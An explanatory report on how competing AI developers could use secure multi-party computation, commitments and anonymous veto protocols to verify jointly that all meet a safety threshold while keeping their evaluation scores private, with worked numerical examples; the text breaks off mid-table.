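# How AI developers could prove that they all meet a safety threshold without disclosing their scores

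## What developers would establish jointly, and why they keep scores private

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Some people inside and outside these companies want developers to agree on a common safety minimum, so that no developer has to be careful alone. The developers would need a way to check whether everyone meets it, but they compete with one another, and each has reasons to keep its detailed results private. Cryptographic methods let several parties compute a joint answer from their numbers without showing those numbers to each other.

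Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, run the same agreed safety test, on which a higher score indicates greater safety. They score 91, 84, 88 and 79. The agreed minimum, or bar, is 80. D falls one point short, so the verdict, which is the answer to "does every developer meet the bar?", is "no". Ideally the public learns only the verdict, without learning any developer's score or that D was the one who fell short.

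No AI developers are known to have run such a procedure with one another, so most of the evidence is indirect. It comes from mathematical proofs about protocols in general, game-theoretic models, prototypes, experience in other fields, and legal and policy documents.

### Evaluations and bars

An evaluation is a structured test of an AI model. Testers may measure what the model can do, such as how many stages of a cyberattack it completes, or how well its safeguards work, such as how often it refuses to help with a weapon. A score is one developer's result on the agreed test.

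By December 2025, twelve developers had published policies that tie their actions to evaluation results, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Nine of the policies define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for new protections. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared, one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

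A safety threshold can therefore set a maximum score for a dangerous capability or a minimum score for a safeguard. Both can be expressed as scores where higher is safer. For example, if a model may complete at most 20 of 100 dangerous tasks, its score can be the number it fails, which must be at least 80. A rule can also combine the two forms. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, so a developer under such a rule can pass with a model below that level or one with sufficient safeguards.

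The number 80 is a simplification. METR found that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks but most other developers do not, and Microsoft states in its policy that it uses qualitative thresholds. A developer whose experts make a qualitative judgement would have to enter a yes or no in the joint procedure instead of a score. The result also depends on how thoroughly the developer tests the model. Seven of the policies commit the developer to drawing out a model's full capabilities, because a half-hearted search can miss a dangerous ability and make the model look safe.

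Equal scores also do not always mean equal safety. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed basing common capability limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which drew on reporting by TechCrunch. OpenAI's figures came from internal code, and outsiders could not verify them. If B and C ran different code, nobody could tell from their scores of 84 and 88 which model was safer. A joint verdict therefore requires all developers to run the same test in the same way.

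The threshold also has to stay fixed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks. The developers' own accounts of their revisions did not identify 64% of the material changes under a strict standard, or 30% under a lenient one. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. The exact shares should be treated with some caution because language models did much of the coding and no second person coded the texts independently. If each developer measured itself against its own framework, the joint verdict could stay at "yes" while developers lowered their thresholds. The agreement therefore has to name a single threshold, and everyone has to be able to see which threshold a given verdict refers to.

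### Why developers keep scores private

Test results can have commercial value. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI published perplexity figures that it described as competitively sensitive. A rival with a series of such figures could estimate how fast OpenAI's training methods are improving. Safety scores are less direct evidence of that, but a test of cyberattack capability also measures programming skill.

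Scores can also reveal a developer's plans. If B learns that D scored 79, B can guess that D's next release will be delayed and time its own launch accordingly. If D learns that A scored 91, D knows that A has eleven points to spare and could drop some costly safeguards without failing. A developer might reasonably worry about either disclosure, even if all its rivals want the agreement to work.

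The remaining reason to keep scores private is that publishing them could help people do harm. A low safeguard score shows attackers which model to target, and a high score for dangerous capability shows thieves which model is worth stealing. Results broken down by task are more dangerous because they show which parts of an attack or a weapon a model can help with. This is a stronger reason to hide task results than to hide the overall score, since an overall score of 79 is of little use to someone who wants to build a weapon.

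Some safety results are already public. According to METR's comparison, OpenAI has disclosed that its o1-preview and o1-mini models reached its "medium" risk level for biological threats. If all four developers in the example were willing to publish their totals, they would need no cryptography. A private verdict is useful only when at least one of them refuses, or when some developers would join an agreement only if their scores stayed hidden.

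### The occasion for a joint verdict

A developer that holds back alone puts itself at a disadvantage and may do the world little good, because its rivals can carry on. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on all laboratories to pause training for six months, but none did. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) says this was because no laboratory could be sure that the others would follow.

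Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a paper of 2023 from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a procedure that would make one developer's test result a reason for all of them to stop. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and holds back its deployment. The developer also pauses work on similar models, restricts access to any already in use, and stops publishing related research.
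3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains and analyses the model and puts safety precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only when certain safety thresholds are reached.

Developers lose some privacy at step 3, when rivals learn that a model has failed. Alaga and Schuett describe three ways to share this news: the developer tells its rivals directly, announces the failure publicly, or informs a third party who tells the rivals. The third party could be an auditor who tests models for several developers under contract. In all three cases, the rivals also need some information about the failed model to work out which of their own models resemble it.

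From a private verdict, A, B and C would learn only that at least one other developer had missed the bar. This protects D, but the others would not know which line of research to stop, so the verdict is a poor replacement for the notice in step 3. It suits a blunter rule, under which everyone waits until everyone passes, and it could also be used at step 5, where the developers need to know whether they may all resume.

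The paper does not say how high the danger threshold should be, and its authors consider this one of the hardest parts of the scheme. They also report a survey of 51 experts in which 93% of respondents agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but there was little support for having laboratories scrutinise one another's work. A procedure that lets developers act on each other's results without seeing them would fit both opinions, although the survey did not ask about such a procedure.

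In 2026 developers began to make their own restraint conditional on that of others. That June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company expected it would slow or temporarily halt its work if developers had systems to verify each other's restraint and its leading rivals verifiably did the same. This is a conditional expectation, which is weaker than a promise. Favaro and Clark added that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

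A joint verdict could trigger a pause or serve as the condition for lifting one, but it could not show that any developer had paused. A safety score describes a model at the time of the test, and D might pass an honest test on Monday and start a secret training run on Tuesday. Favaro and Clark consider training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos. Anthropic's condition concerns what developers are doing, so a full agreement would need evidence of that as well as of model safety.

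The next statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was published in July and signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The letter does not bind any company, and Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it does not ask anyone to slow down now. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines,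 commented when he signed that laboratories should start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government becomes involved.

In September a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on frontier laboratories to set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties could verify. Later that month *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). For verification, Amodei proposed that each company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, which he called "the key step for verifiability".

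OpenAI said that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September had hurt it competitively, and that it had done so without knowing whether other laboratories met comparable standards. A joint verdict would provide much of that missing information. By the end of November, the emphasis had shifted from pauses to conditions for continuing, and OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models cross each capability threshold. Pachocki had argued on 22 November that developers should agree on shared measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements that each threshold requires, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

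Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also published on 30 November, called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable but supported slowing it down. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, his five principles for legislation include letting regulators block models that exceed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, on its own initiative. Together with OpenAI's pause, this counts against the claim that no laboratory can ever slow down alone, since both companies evidently could for some weeks. The argument for a joint verdict is stronger when the delay is long, or when a developer has to wait for a rival that may never be ready.

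### Four ways to get the verdict

A procedure for A, B, C and D should meet five requirements. The verdict has to be correct, which means "no" while D is at 79 and "yes" if D reaches 80. The scores have to stay private. The inputs have to be truthful, so that D cannot enter 81. No party should learn the verdict before the others or see their scores before its own is final. Outsiders, such as a regulator or a journalist, should be able to check the result.

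The developers could publish their scores, or hand them to a human intermediary who announces only the verdict. They could also send the scores to an enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a processor designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading the data inside. The enclave issues an attestation, a signed statement of the program it is running. Or they could use secure multi-party computation (MPC), a protocol that lets parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only its output.

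| Requirement | Publish the scores | Human intermediary | Enclave | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | Yes; anyone can compare four numbers with 80 | If the intermediary is honest and careful | If the program and the chip are sound | Yes, within the protocol's assumptions about cheating |
| Private scores | No | Private from rivals, known to the intermediary | Yes, unless someone breaks the chip's protection | Yes, unless too many parties pool what they hold |
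| Truthful inputs | Not ensured | Good prospects, if the intermediary runs or inspects the tests | Only if the test itself runs in an enclave | Not ensured |
| No early advantage | Only if all publish at the same moment | If the intermediary tells everyone at once | The machine's operator may hold back the output | Depends on the protocol; a party may quit once it knows the verdict |
| Checking by outsiders | They can check the comparison, not the scores | They must trust the intermediary | They can check the attestation | Only with additional public proofs |

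The human intermediary looks strong on this comparison and is the option closest to current practice. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. An evaluator with the same access to A, B, C and D could measure all four scores and announce the verdict, but one body would then hold every developer's secrets. Agreement on such a body would be hardest across borders, which is where the case for MPC is strongest, and Favaro and Clark say that a meaningful pause needs laboratories in several countries. The two methods can also be used together. A separate evaluator at each developer would measure and sign the score, and an MPC protocol would combine the four signed scores without bringing them together in one place.

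Cryptographers judge MPC against an ideal trusted party, an imagined honest intermediary who takes the inputs and returns only the output. A protocol is secure if it reveals no more than this party would. Even with the ideal party, A in the example could work out that someone else had missed the bar. Residual leakage is what a party can infer from the verdict and its own input, and no protocol can remove it without changing the verdict. The ideal party would also accept whatever number D submitted, so a protocol can be secure in the cryptographic sense and still return "yes" because D lied.

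Security also depends on how the parties behave. Semi-honest parties follow the protocol but try to learn more from the messages they receive. Malicious parties may deviate from it, for instance by sending false messages or dropping out halfway.

Many MPC protocols start with secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces that reveal nothing about it unless enough of them are combined. Developer A could split its score of 91 into 37, 512, 301 and 241, which add up to 1,091, or 91 once the thousands are dropped. If A draws three of the pieces at random and chooses the fourth to make the sum correct, any three pieces are consistent with every possible score.

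A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret number without revealing it, and its owner can later open it to show the number. Once D has committed to 79, it cannot later claim the number was 81. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. With one, A could prove that its committed number is at least 80 without revealing that it is 91. Together, these tools make public auditability possible, which means that someone who took no part can check that the verdict follows from the committed inputs. Neither tool shows that a committed number came from a real test.

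The developers must also choose what the verdict means. Under a veto rule, the verdict is "yes" only if no party objects, so D's shortfall alone produces the "no" in the example. Under a k-of-n rule, the verdict is "yes" if at least k of the n parties say yes. If k is three, the same four scores would give a "yes", and D could go ahead with a model that had failed the test.

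## Proofs: computing one joint verdict from secret inputs

In *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth. The four developers have an easier problem because each compares its score with a public threshold, not with a rival's score. Their protocol can be much simpler than Yao's, but his is a good place to start because it shows how two people can compare numbers without putting both numbers in one place.

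Suppose Alice has i millions and Bob has j, both whole numbers from 1 to 10. Anyone can encrypt a number with Alice's public key, but only she can decrypt it.

1. Bob picks a large random number x, encrypts it with Alice's key and gets k. He sends her k − j + 1.
2. Alice decrypts ten consecutive numbers, starting with the one she received. The j-th number is k, so her j-th result is Bob's x, but all ten results look equally random to her.
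3. She divides the ten results by a prime number and keeps the remainders. She leaves the first i remainders alone, adds 1 to each of the others, and sends Bob the prime and the list.
4. Bob looks at the j-th entry. If it matches the remainder of his x, Alice added nothing there, so i is at least j. If it does not match, Bob is richer.
5. Bob tells Alice the result.

Bob cannot decrypt the other nine numbers, so he cannot see where Alice's additions begin. Alice needs one decryption for each possible value, so her work grows with the range. A score from 0 to 100 takes 101 decryptions, but a fortune counted in dollars would take far too many.

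Yao also proved that two parties can privately compute any yes-or-no function that a circuit of simple logical operations can compute, and that the amount of data they have to send grows in proportion to the size of the circuit. He extended the idea to any number of parties and listed secret voting among its uses, where a committee decides on an action without any member learning another's opinion. The developers' verdict is a vote of this kind. Yao recognised that no protocol can stop a participant from entering a false number.

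### Splitting a secret into shares

Splitting A's score of 91 into four random pieces, or shares, was an example of additive sharing. The calculations below use the same method modulo 101, meaning the parties divide every result by 101 and keep the remainder. So 60 + 50 gives 9, and −1 is the same as 100.

To share the number 1 among four parties, D could draw 5, 96 and 33 at random and then choose 69, so that the four numbers add up to 203, which is 1 more than twice 101. With additive sharing, nobody can recover the secret if one party loses its share or refuses to hand it over.

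Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme avoids this by hiding the secret in a line or a curve. Suppose D wants any two of the four parties to be able to recover the number 1. D draws a random slope, say 30, and uses the line 1 + 30x. It gives A, B and C the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 31, 61 and 91, and keeps the height at x = 4, which is 121, or 20 modulo 101.

A and C can now recover the secret together. The line rises by 60 over the two steps between their points, so it rises by 30 per step and its value at x = 0, the secret, is 1. A alone learns nothing from its 31, because D was equally likely to draw a slope of 30, which would make the secret 1, or a slope of 31, which would make it 0. Recovery would take three parties with a parabola, and t + 1 with a curve of degree t.

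Both kinds of shares make joint calculation possible because the parties can add secrets without sending each other anything. If each party adds its share of one secret to its share of another, the results are shares of the sum.

### The verdict from four failure flags

The threshold of 80 is public and applies to each developer separately, so each can check its own score in-house. A, B and C pass, and D fails. Each developer keeps its score private and enters only a one-bit failure flag into the protocol, 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure. Even if someone completely broke the cryptography, they would learn that D had failed but not that it scored 79.

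Each developer splits its flag into four additive shares, keeps one and sends one to each of the other developers. Each row below shows the shares of one developer's flag, and each column shows the shares one developer holds after the exchange.

| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Held by D | Total modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's flag | 17 | 58 | 90 | 37 | 0 |
| B's flag | 44 | 9 | 71 | 78 | 0 |
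| C's flag | 62 | 35 | 20 | 85 | 0 |
| D's flag | 5 | 96 | 33 | 69 | 1 |
| Share of F | 27 | 97 | 12 | 67 | 1 |

Each developer adds up its own column to get a share of F, the number of developers that failed. Announcing these shares would reveal that F is 1, which is too much information because the public would then know how many developers missed the threshold. If two developers had failed, each would also learn that exactly one other had failed.

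They therefore multiply F by a secret random number r before they open anything. If F is 0, rF is 0 whatever r is, and the verdict is "yes". If F is not 0, rF is a random number from 1 to 100. For example, if one developer failed and r = 29, the developers open rF, see 29, and conclude that somebody failed. They would also see 29 with two failures and r = 65, three failures and r = 77, or four failures and r = 83. These values of r are equally likely, so 29 does not reveal how many developers failed.

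This works because 101 is prime, so a product can be 0 only if one of its factors is 0. Modulo 100, two failures and r = 50 would give 2 × 50 = 100, which counts as 0, so the verdict would be a false "yes".

Nobody may know r, because anyone who did could divide by it to get F. Each developer therefore contributes a secret random number, and r is the sum of the four, which they never reveal. The chance that r is 0 is 1 in 101, and that would also produce a false "yes". To rule this out, the developers can create a second secret random number s and reveal only the product rs. If rs is not 0, then r is not 0 either, and rs reveals nothing else about r because s is secret. A real system would also use a much larger prime, which makes such accidents and lucky guesses extremely unlikely.

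### Multiplying two numbers that nobody knows

Each developer could do the addition on its own shares. Multiplication is harder because rF depends on every combination of one developer's share of r and another's share of F. The textbook *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* explains a method by Donald Beaver that does most of the work before the inputs exist.

The parties prepare shares of three numbers, a, b and c, where a and b are random and secret and c is their product. These numbers are a Beaver triple. Later, when the parties want to multiply r by F, they open two differences: d = r − a and e = F − b. Because a and b are random, d and e look random too and reveal nothing about r or F. The product then follows from ordinary algebra:

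rF = (d + a)(e + b) = de + db + ea + c

On the right-hand side, d and e are public and the developers hold shares of a, b and c. Multiplying a share by a public number is as easy as adding shares. Each developer computes d times its share of b, plus e times its share of a, plus its share of c, and one of them (here A) also adds de. In the example, a is 50, b is 7 and c is 350, which is 47 modulo 101.

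| | A | B | C | D | Total modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of F | 27 | 97 | 12 | 67 | 1 |
| Share of r | 40 | 88 | 13 | 90 | 29 |
| Share of a | 11 | 72 | 30 | 38 | 50 |
| Share of b | 64 | 25 | 81 | 39 | 7 |
| Share of c | 93 | 6 | 54 | 96 | 47 |
| Share of d, announced | 29 | 16 | 84 | 52 | 80 |
| Share of e, announced | 64 | 72 | 32 | 28 | 95 |
| Share of rF, announced last | 21 | 59 | 92 | 59 | 29 |

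A reader can check any column with a calculator. For example, B's last entry is 80 × 25 + 95 × 72 + 6 = 8,846, which reduces to 59 modulo 101.

The parties must use each triple only once. If they masked two secrets with the same a, anyone could subtract one announced difference from the other and learn how far apart the secrets are.

One way to make the triple is with an older multiplication method, the BGW protocol of 1988, which uses Shamir's shares. Suppose the parties hold shares of a and b on two lines. If each party multiplies its two shares, the results lie on a parabola whose height at 0 is ab. Three points determine a parabola, and its height at 0 is three times the height of the first point, minus three times that of the second, plus that of the third. Each party keeps its point secret and shares it along a new line. The parties then combine these new shares with the weights 3,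 −3 and 1, which gives them shares of ab on a line again. With curves of degree t this takes 2t + 1 parties, so it works only if fewer than half of the parties might collude. Other methods make triples without that condition, but they require more computation or communication.

### Inputs of 100 and altered shares

The example so far assumes that everyone follows the rules. Suppose C wants the verdict to be "yes" even though D has honestly reported a failure. C enters 100 in place of its flag. The flags now add up to 101, which is 0 modulo 101, so the verdict is "yes". C has cancelled D's report, and no one else can tell, because a share of 100 looks like a share of any other number.

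Each developer therefore has to prove that its flag f is 0 or 1. The parties can use another triple to compute f(f − 1) and open the result. The result is 0 for both permitted values and no others, so it doesn't reveal which one an honest developer entered. C's 100 would give 100 × 99, which is 2 modulo 101, and everyone would see that C had cheated. A zero-knowledge proof attached to a commitment can also show that f is 0 or 1, but neither method stops D from entering a false 0.

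C could also enter an honest flag and tamper later. If it adds 100 to its share of F, the effect is the same as before. Or it could wait until the others have announced their shares of rF, which are 21, 59 and 59, and then announce 63 instead of 92. The total would then be 202, which is 0. C can do this without knowing r or F, as long as it announces last.

If the developers commit to their final shares before anyone opens them, C can no longer choose its share after seeing the others. To catch earlier tampering, many protocols attach a tag to every shared number. The tag is the number multiplied by a secret key, and the parties hold both the tag and the key in shares. If C changes a number by 100, it must change the tag by 100 times the key to avoid detection, but it can only guess the key. Modulo 101, it would guess correctly about once in 101 attempts, which is another reason real systems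 use a large prime.

The whole calculation needs only one multiplication for the verdict, one for each flag, and one for the check on r, plus the tags. Dedicated veto protocols compute the same verdict without multiplying shares.

### When developers have to compare the scores themselves

The local comparison works only while the bar is public and applies to one developer at a time. A regulator might prefer to keep the bar secret so that developers cannot tune a model to barely pass. An agreement might also set a bar for the average score. The four scores in the example add up to 342, an average of 85.5, so an average bar of 85 would give a "yes" even though D is below 80. The developers can easily add shared scores (with a prime above 400, so that the total does not wrap around), but they must then determine whether the secret total is at least 340 without revealing it.

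They would also need a full comparison to find out who is ahead. Straumli AI, a company that designs tools to help developers, auditors and regulators coordinate, proposed such a comparison, called the Responsible Pioneer Protocol. It builds on solutions to Yao's millionaires' problem. Each laboratory enters a private measure of its progress and learns whether any competitor is ahead by more than a set margin, for example 10%. The hope is that knowing nobody is far ahead will make it easier for laboratories to be cautious. The protocol was one of five ideas that Straumli presented. The company was already using only one of them, a different tool for sharing test questions without their answers.

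Suppose laboratories A, B, C and D have reached 60, 52, 55 and 50 on some measure of capability. C would get the answer "no", because no rival is above 60.5, which is 10% more than C's figure. D would get "yes", because A's 60 is above 55, which is 10% more than D's figure. To avoid fractions, the protocol can compare ten times the rival's figure with eleven times the laboratory's own. Each laboratory needs three comparisons, and the protocol combines them so that the laboratory learns only whether at least one was "yes".

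The proposal therefore reassures C but not D. D now knows that someone is well ahead, though not who, and may decide to hurry. A joint safety verdict carries less of this risk because it gives no information about who leads. In *The Multiple Millionaires' Problem*, Tassa and Yanai (2024) study a related task, where several parties learn only which of them hold the highest number. That would tell rival laboratories who leads, which is more than the Responsible Pioneer Protocol is meant to disclose.

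A secure comparison usually works on the binary digits of the two numbers. Suppose a regulator holds the secret bar of 80, which is 1010000 in binary, and D holds a score of 79, which is 1001111. To decide whether the score reaches the bar, the comparison goes through the digits from right to left and keeps a running answer, which starts at 1. Wherever the two digits differ, the answer becomes the score's digit; otherwise it stays the same. For 79, the answer stays at 1 through the four digits on the right, falls to 0 at the fifth, and remains 0, so D has not reached the bar.

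Each step of this rule is a short formula. If x is the score's digit, y the bar's digit and c the running answer, the new answer is

x XOR ((x XOR c) AND (y XOR c))

where XOR is addition modulo 2 and AND is multiplication. A comparison of two seven-digit numbers therefore needs seven ANDs. The parties share every digit additively modulo 2, do the XORs on their own, and cooperate only for the ANDs.

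For an AND, they can use Beaver triples again or oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers several values and the receiver chooses one to receive without the sender finding out which. In the textbook's two-party version, the sender knows its own shares of the two digits but not the receiver's, which have four possible combinations. The sender computes the result for each combination, hides all four results with the same random bit, and lets the receiver choose the one that matches its shares. The receiver's value and the random bit are then shares of the result. Larger groups do this in pairs.

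Two parties can also use a garbled circuit, another idea of Yao's. One party builds the circuit and assigns two random keys to every wire, one meaning 0 and one meaning 1. For each gate, it encrypts a table of four entries. The two keys on the incoming wires open exactly one entry, which contains the right key for the outgoing wire. The other party works through the circuit with one key per wire and never learns whether a key means 0 or 1. At the end, it receives a list that translates the last keys into an answer.

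### Coalitions and early exits

In *An Introduction to Multi-Party Computation*, Keller (2025) writes that the two central questions in choosing a protocol are how many of the parties are honest and whether the dishonest ones still follow the protocol. MP-SPDZ, software that Keller maintains, offers more than 40 protocol variants to suit different answers.

| How many of n parties may cheat | What protocols can guarantee for any function | With four developers |
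|---|---|---|
| Fewer than a third | Privacy, a correct result, and delivery of the result to every honest party | One cheater |
| Fewer than half | The same, if the parties also have a broadcast channel, on which all receive the same message | One cheater |
| Half or more | Privacy and a correct result, but cheaters may keep the result from the others | Up to three cheaters |

These guarantees hold in principle for every function, under assumptions about the network and, in some cases, about the difficulty of certain mathematical problems. With four developers, an honest majority means at least three, so a protocol that requires an honest majority is unsafe if two developers collude. Two companies with a common investor or a close partnership might collude. Rivals who do not trust one another therefore have good reason to choose a protocol that protects privacy against any number of colluders,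 even though one developer may then learn the result and quit before the others learn it.

Some protocols catch a cheater with a known probability, such as one half. They offer more protection than protocols that trust everyone to follow the rules, and they need less computation than protocols that defend against every deviation. They make sense where a cheater would lose more by being caught than it could gain by cheating, which may well be true of a company that has signed a public safety agreement.

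Walking out is easiest at the last step. After A, B and C announce their shares of rF, D can add its own in private, learn the verdict, and announce nothing. If D committed to its share beforehand, it can't change the share, but it can still refuse to open the commitment. Shamir's shares would let the other three recover rF without D, but they would also let any two developers who collude recover every flag.

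Cleve proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (1986) that no arrangement of the messages removes this problem in general. He considered two parties who exchange messages for r rounds to agree on a random bit. In every round, each party must have a default answer ready in case the other quits. The two defaults are independent before the first message and should agree at the end, so they have to become linked at some point in between. A party that watches its own default can quit at a moment that pushes the other's answer in the direction it wants.

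For a protocol with r rounds, Cleve wrote down 4r + 1 simple strategies for quitting and calculated their average effect. If the two parties normally agree with probability ½ + ε, at least one of the strategies biases the honest party's bit by ε/(4r + 1) or more. For parties that always agree, ε is ½, so one of them can move the probability of an outcome from 50% to at least 51.2% with ten rounds, and to at least 50.12% with a hundred. More rounds reduce the bias but never make it negligible in the cryptographer's sense. The same holds for larger groups if half of the parties are faulty, because each half can be treated as one big party. Beimel, Omri and Orlov note in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* that for more than two decades the best known protocols did worse than this limit, leaving a bias of about t/√r with t corrupted parties.

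A method that could compute every function fairly could also flip a fair coin, for instance by adding two random bits. Cleve's theorem therefore rules out such a method when half or more of the parties may cheat. Some functions can still be computed fairly, however. In 2008 Dov Gordon, Carmit Hazay, Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell showed that two parties can fairly compute the AND or the OR of their bits, and also Yao's comparison if the inputs come from a small range. In 2009 Gordon and Katz gave a fair protocol for the OR of bits from any number of parties, however many of the parties cheat.

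This matters for the developers because "at least one of us failed" is an OR of their failure flags. The example shows why an OR is easier than a coin flip. Suppose D sees the verdict and quits, and the other three repeat the calculation without it. If D had entered 0, the others get the same answer that D saw. If D had entered 1, the verdict was going to be "no" whatever the others entered, so D learned nothing about them by seeing it first.

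The agreement should therefore say what happens when a developer quits. The remaining developers should repeat the calculation with the flags they have already committed to, and publish the result with the name of the developer that left. Counting the quitter as a failure would bring the unfairness back, because a developer that had entered 0 could see the true verdict and then leave, and the others would be left with an uninformative "no".

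### What a security proof covers

A security proof compares the real protocol with the ideal trusted party. To show that C learns nothing improper, the prover describes a simulator, a program that receives only C's flag and the verdict and must imitate every message C would have seen. If C cannot tell the imitation from the real messages, C learned nothing from them beyond the verdict. The simulation is easy in the rF protocol when the parties follow the rules. The shares C receives are random numbers, as are d and e, and the final value is 0 if the verdict is "yes" and a random number from 1 to 100 if it is "no". The simulator can produce all of these.

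Such a proof covers every attack that fits its model, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But it applies only to the protocol exactly as written, with the stated number of cheaters and kind of network. A protocol that is secure on its own may be insecure when the same parties run several at once, for example one for each safety test, and only a stronger type of proof covers that situation. *Peeking Into the Future* describes another problem, in protocols that run in rounds. Their proofs assume that each party waits until a round is over before sending its next message, but software often skips the wait. An attacker can then push some honest parties ahead and read their next messages early.

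*When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC* (Brüggemann and Schneider, 2026) reports a gap of this kind in protocols that researchers had published with proofs at leading conferences. The paper examines four protocols for three or four parties, one of whom may be malicious. This is close to the developers' situation. In these protocols two parties can compute each message, so the receiver can check one copy against the other. To save time, the protocols delay all the checks until just before the end and compress them into short digests called hashes.

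The delay lets a cheater learn a secret before the honest parties notice the fraud and stop. The cheater sends one honest party a number that is too large by 1. That party continues with the wrong number, while the other honest party continues with the right one. When the final checks arrive, the cheater has a correct message from one of them and a hash of the faulty message from the other. The two messages differ by the share of the secret that the cheater was missing, so it can try possible values for that share until one matches the hash.

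Brüggemann and Schneider demonstrated attacks on three of the four protocols (Trident, Fantastic Four and Quad). In the fourth, SWIFT, they found a gap in the proof and an imprecise description that would permit a similar attack. Their smallest example is two multiplications in a row. If the developers had multiplied two random numbers to get r and then multiplied r by F, they would have followed this pattern, and a cheater using Trident could have recovered the number of failures.

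The published proofs covered a simpler version that checks every message at once. The papers described the faster version in their text but left it out of the formal protocol. Three software packages, including MP-SPDZ, had inherited the flaw. Brüggemann and Schneider told the maintainers on 30 January 2026 and published on 15 March, after the maintainers had fixed the software or added warnings.

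Their repair uses the same method as the developers' verdict. The parties subtract the two hashes in each pair, multiply each difference by a secret random number, add up the results and reveal only the total. If the total is zero, all the checks succeeded; any other value is random and does not show which check failed. In May, Brüggemann and Schneider updated their paper to clarify that the random numbers must stay secret, and r must stay secret for the same reason. In *To Catch a Cheater*, Baum (2026) described how he repaired ORQ, another of the three packages, and remarked that "even seemingly harmless optimizations can break privacy".

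The developers would not need the delayed checks, which save time in calculations with long chains of multiplications, such as training a neural network on secret data. Brüggemann and Schneider note that checking after every layer of multiplications is efficient for short chains, and the four flags need only a few layers. A group that only occasionally computes a single bit can use this slower version, which is the one the proof covers.

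## Proofs: veto and k-of-n voting

The developers can check whether they all passed by holding a veto vote, in which any developer that failed the test casts a veto. The flag protocol runs this vote on secret shares, but it needs a private channel between every pair of developers and a supply of Beaver triples. Some dedicated veto protocols need only a public bulletin board.

### Coins behind the menus

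*The Dining Cryptographers Problem* (Chaum, 1988) describes three cryptographers whose dinner bill someone has paid anonymously. They want to know whether the payer was one of them or the US National Security Agency, without revealing which of them paid if one did. Each pair tosses a coin that only those two can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins he sees are the same or different, but a cryptographer who paid announces the opposite of what he sees. Because two people see each coin, the number of "different" announcements is even if none of them paid and odd if one did. The other two cannot tell who paid, because each of them sees only two of the three coins.

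If "I paid" becomes "I failed the test", the announcements show whether every developer passed, and the secrecy doesn't depend on any mathematical assumption. But if two developers fail, the number of "different" announcements is even, just as it is when everyone passes, so the verdict is "yes" despite two unsafe models. Whoever speaks last can also force a "yes" by picking the announcement that makes the total even. And if every pair shares a secret, four developers need six secrets and twenty need 190.

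### A veto in two rounds

Hao and Zieliński (2009), in *A 2-Round Anonymous Veto Protocol*, kept the idea of secrets that cancel but moved it into exponents. A small example uses the powers of 2 modulo 23, which are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which they repeat. Exponents therefore count modulo 11. Anyone can raise 2 to a given power, but in a large group nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result to the exponent. This is the discrete logarithm problem. (With only eleven powers, a reader can look the exponent up in the list.)

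Suppose three of the developers, A, B and D, choose the secret keys 3, 5 and 7.

1. Each developer publishes 2 raised to its secret key.
2. Each works out a combined key. It multiplies the published keys of the developers before it in the list and divides by the keys of those after it. For A this is 1/(9 × 13), or 1/2, which is 12 because 2 × 12 leaves a remainder of 1.
3. A developer that passed raises its combined key to its secret key and publishes the result. A developer that failed uses a random exponent instead.
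4. Anyone can multiply the results. A product of 1 means that nobody objected.

| | A | B | D | Product modulo 23 |
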